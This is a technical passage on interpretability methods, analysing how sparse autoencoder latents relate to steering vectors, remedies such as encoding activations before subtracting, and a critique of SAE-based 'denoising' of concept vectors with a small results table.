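Mayne and colleagues identified another problem that restoring the offset would not fix. A steering vector can work partly by suppressing a feature, but SAE latents cannot take negative values. For example, if a toy SAE had a latent for class B and none for class A, the vector towards class A would have a component of −2 along that latent's direction, but the latent's activation would be zero.

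Among latents active on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the behaviour. Across the seven behaviours, 44 to 58 of the 100 latents with the largest differences had negative differences. We would expect roughly half to be negative when comparing two similar sets of text, so the counts show that negative components are common, but not that suppressing them causes the change in behaviour.

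A negative component can also activate an unrelated latent. Latent 14004 was active on prompts without corrigible answers, so the steering vector had a negative component along that latent's direction. This direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of latent 3517, which was rarely active on either kind of prompt. The SAE therefore activated latent 3517 to represent the negative component.

### Restoring the offset before encoding

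The most direct remedy is to encode the activations with the property and those without it separately, then subtract their latents. Each input then contains the offset, and the differences between latents can be negative. Mayne and colleagues proposed doing this for each pair of prompts but left testing it to future work.

It matters whether one encodes individual activations or only the class means, because a latent ignores everything below its threshold. Suppose a toy latent reads the class coordinate with an encoder bias of −1.5. The class means score −0.5 and −2.5, so the latent is inactive for both, and subtracting gives zero. On individual tokens, the latent is active on 31% of class A and 0.6% of class B. Encoding every example and then averaging preserves this difference:

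m₁ − m₀ = D(h̄₁ − h̄₀) + (ε̄₁ − ε̄₀)

Here h̄ is the average vector of latents in each class, and ε̄ is the average reconstruction error. The decoder bias cancels. The last bracket is the part of the steering vector that the latents do not explain, so its length is worth reporting alongside any list of top latents. Mayne and colleagues warn that using the SAE on both sides increases the possible error. Steering with D(h̄₁ − h̄₀) alone would show whether the explained part produces the behaviour.

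Another option is to add the data-set mean μ back to v, encode the sum, and subtract the latents for μ. In the toy data, the input is then (100, 2, 0), which is close to an ordinary token. If one starts from m₀ instead of μ, then m₀ + v is m₁, so this is the same as encoding the two class means, and it also misses changes in latents that stay below their thresholds at both means. Adding v to many real activations and averaging the changes in the latents avoids this problem.

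This version measures how the vector changes the latents on the chosen text, which is slightly different. Mayne and colleagues point out that the same vector may activate one latent in some contexts and suppress an opposite one in others. It is therefore best to start from the activations that the researcher plans to steer.

### Filtering activations through an SAE

An SAE can also help to compute the steering vector in the first place. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, encode each training activation, select the k latents that best separate the classes, multiply those latents by a factor m, and decode. They add the original reconstruction error back, and then compute a difference of means or train a probe on the result. For the difference of means, the steps reduce to

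v′ = v + (m − 1) Σ (h̄₁ⱼ − h̄₀ⱼ)Dⱼ

where the sum runs over the selected latents. The method is called denoising, but it removes nothing. It adds an extra push along selected decoder directions, and with m between 10 and 100 that push can dominate. If one selected latent carried the whole class difference in the toy data, m = 10 would turn (1.41, 2, 0) into (1.41, 20, 0) and raise its cosine with the true direction from 0.82 to above 0.99. A latent for a confound would grow just as much.

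The method avoids both problems that Mayne and colleagues found, because the SAE receives only real activations and the class differences can be negative. But its selection rule depends on scale, because it divides the difference between the class averages by the sum of the variances rather than by a standard deviation. Multiplying all of a latent's values by ten therefore reduces its score to a tenth.

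Zhao and colleagues tested six concepts, such as sycophancy and positive product reviews, with 50 prompts each. They measured how much steering raised the percentage of outputs with the desired behaviour. Averaged over the six concepts, their results are:

| Model | Difference of means | With SAE | Probe | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.0 | 25.7 | 9.7 | 18.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.0 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 10.3 |

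In both models, the plain difference of means again steered better than the plain probe. The SAE step improved steering for every concept in Llama, by 2 to 16 percentage points. In Gemma, the difference of means improved for three concepts, stayed the same for two and got worse for one. With 50 prompts, one changed answer moves a result by two points, so many of these gains reflect changed answers on only one to three prompts. The SAE versions also had more settings to tune, with 35 combinations of k and m for Llama. Unless the researchers chose the settings on separate prompts, picking the best combination would produce some improvement by chance.
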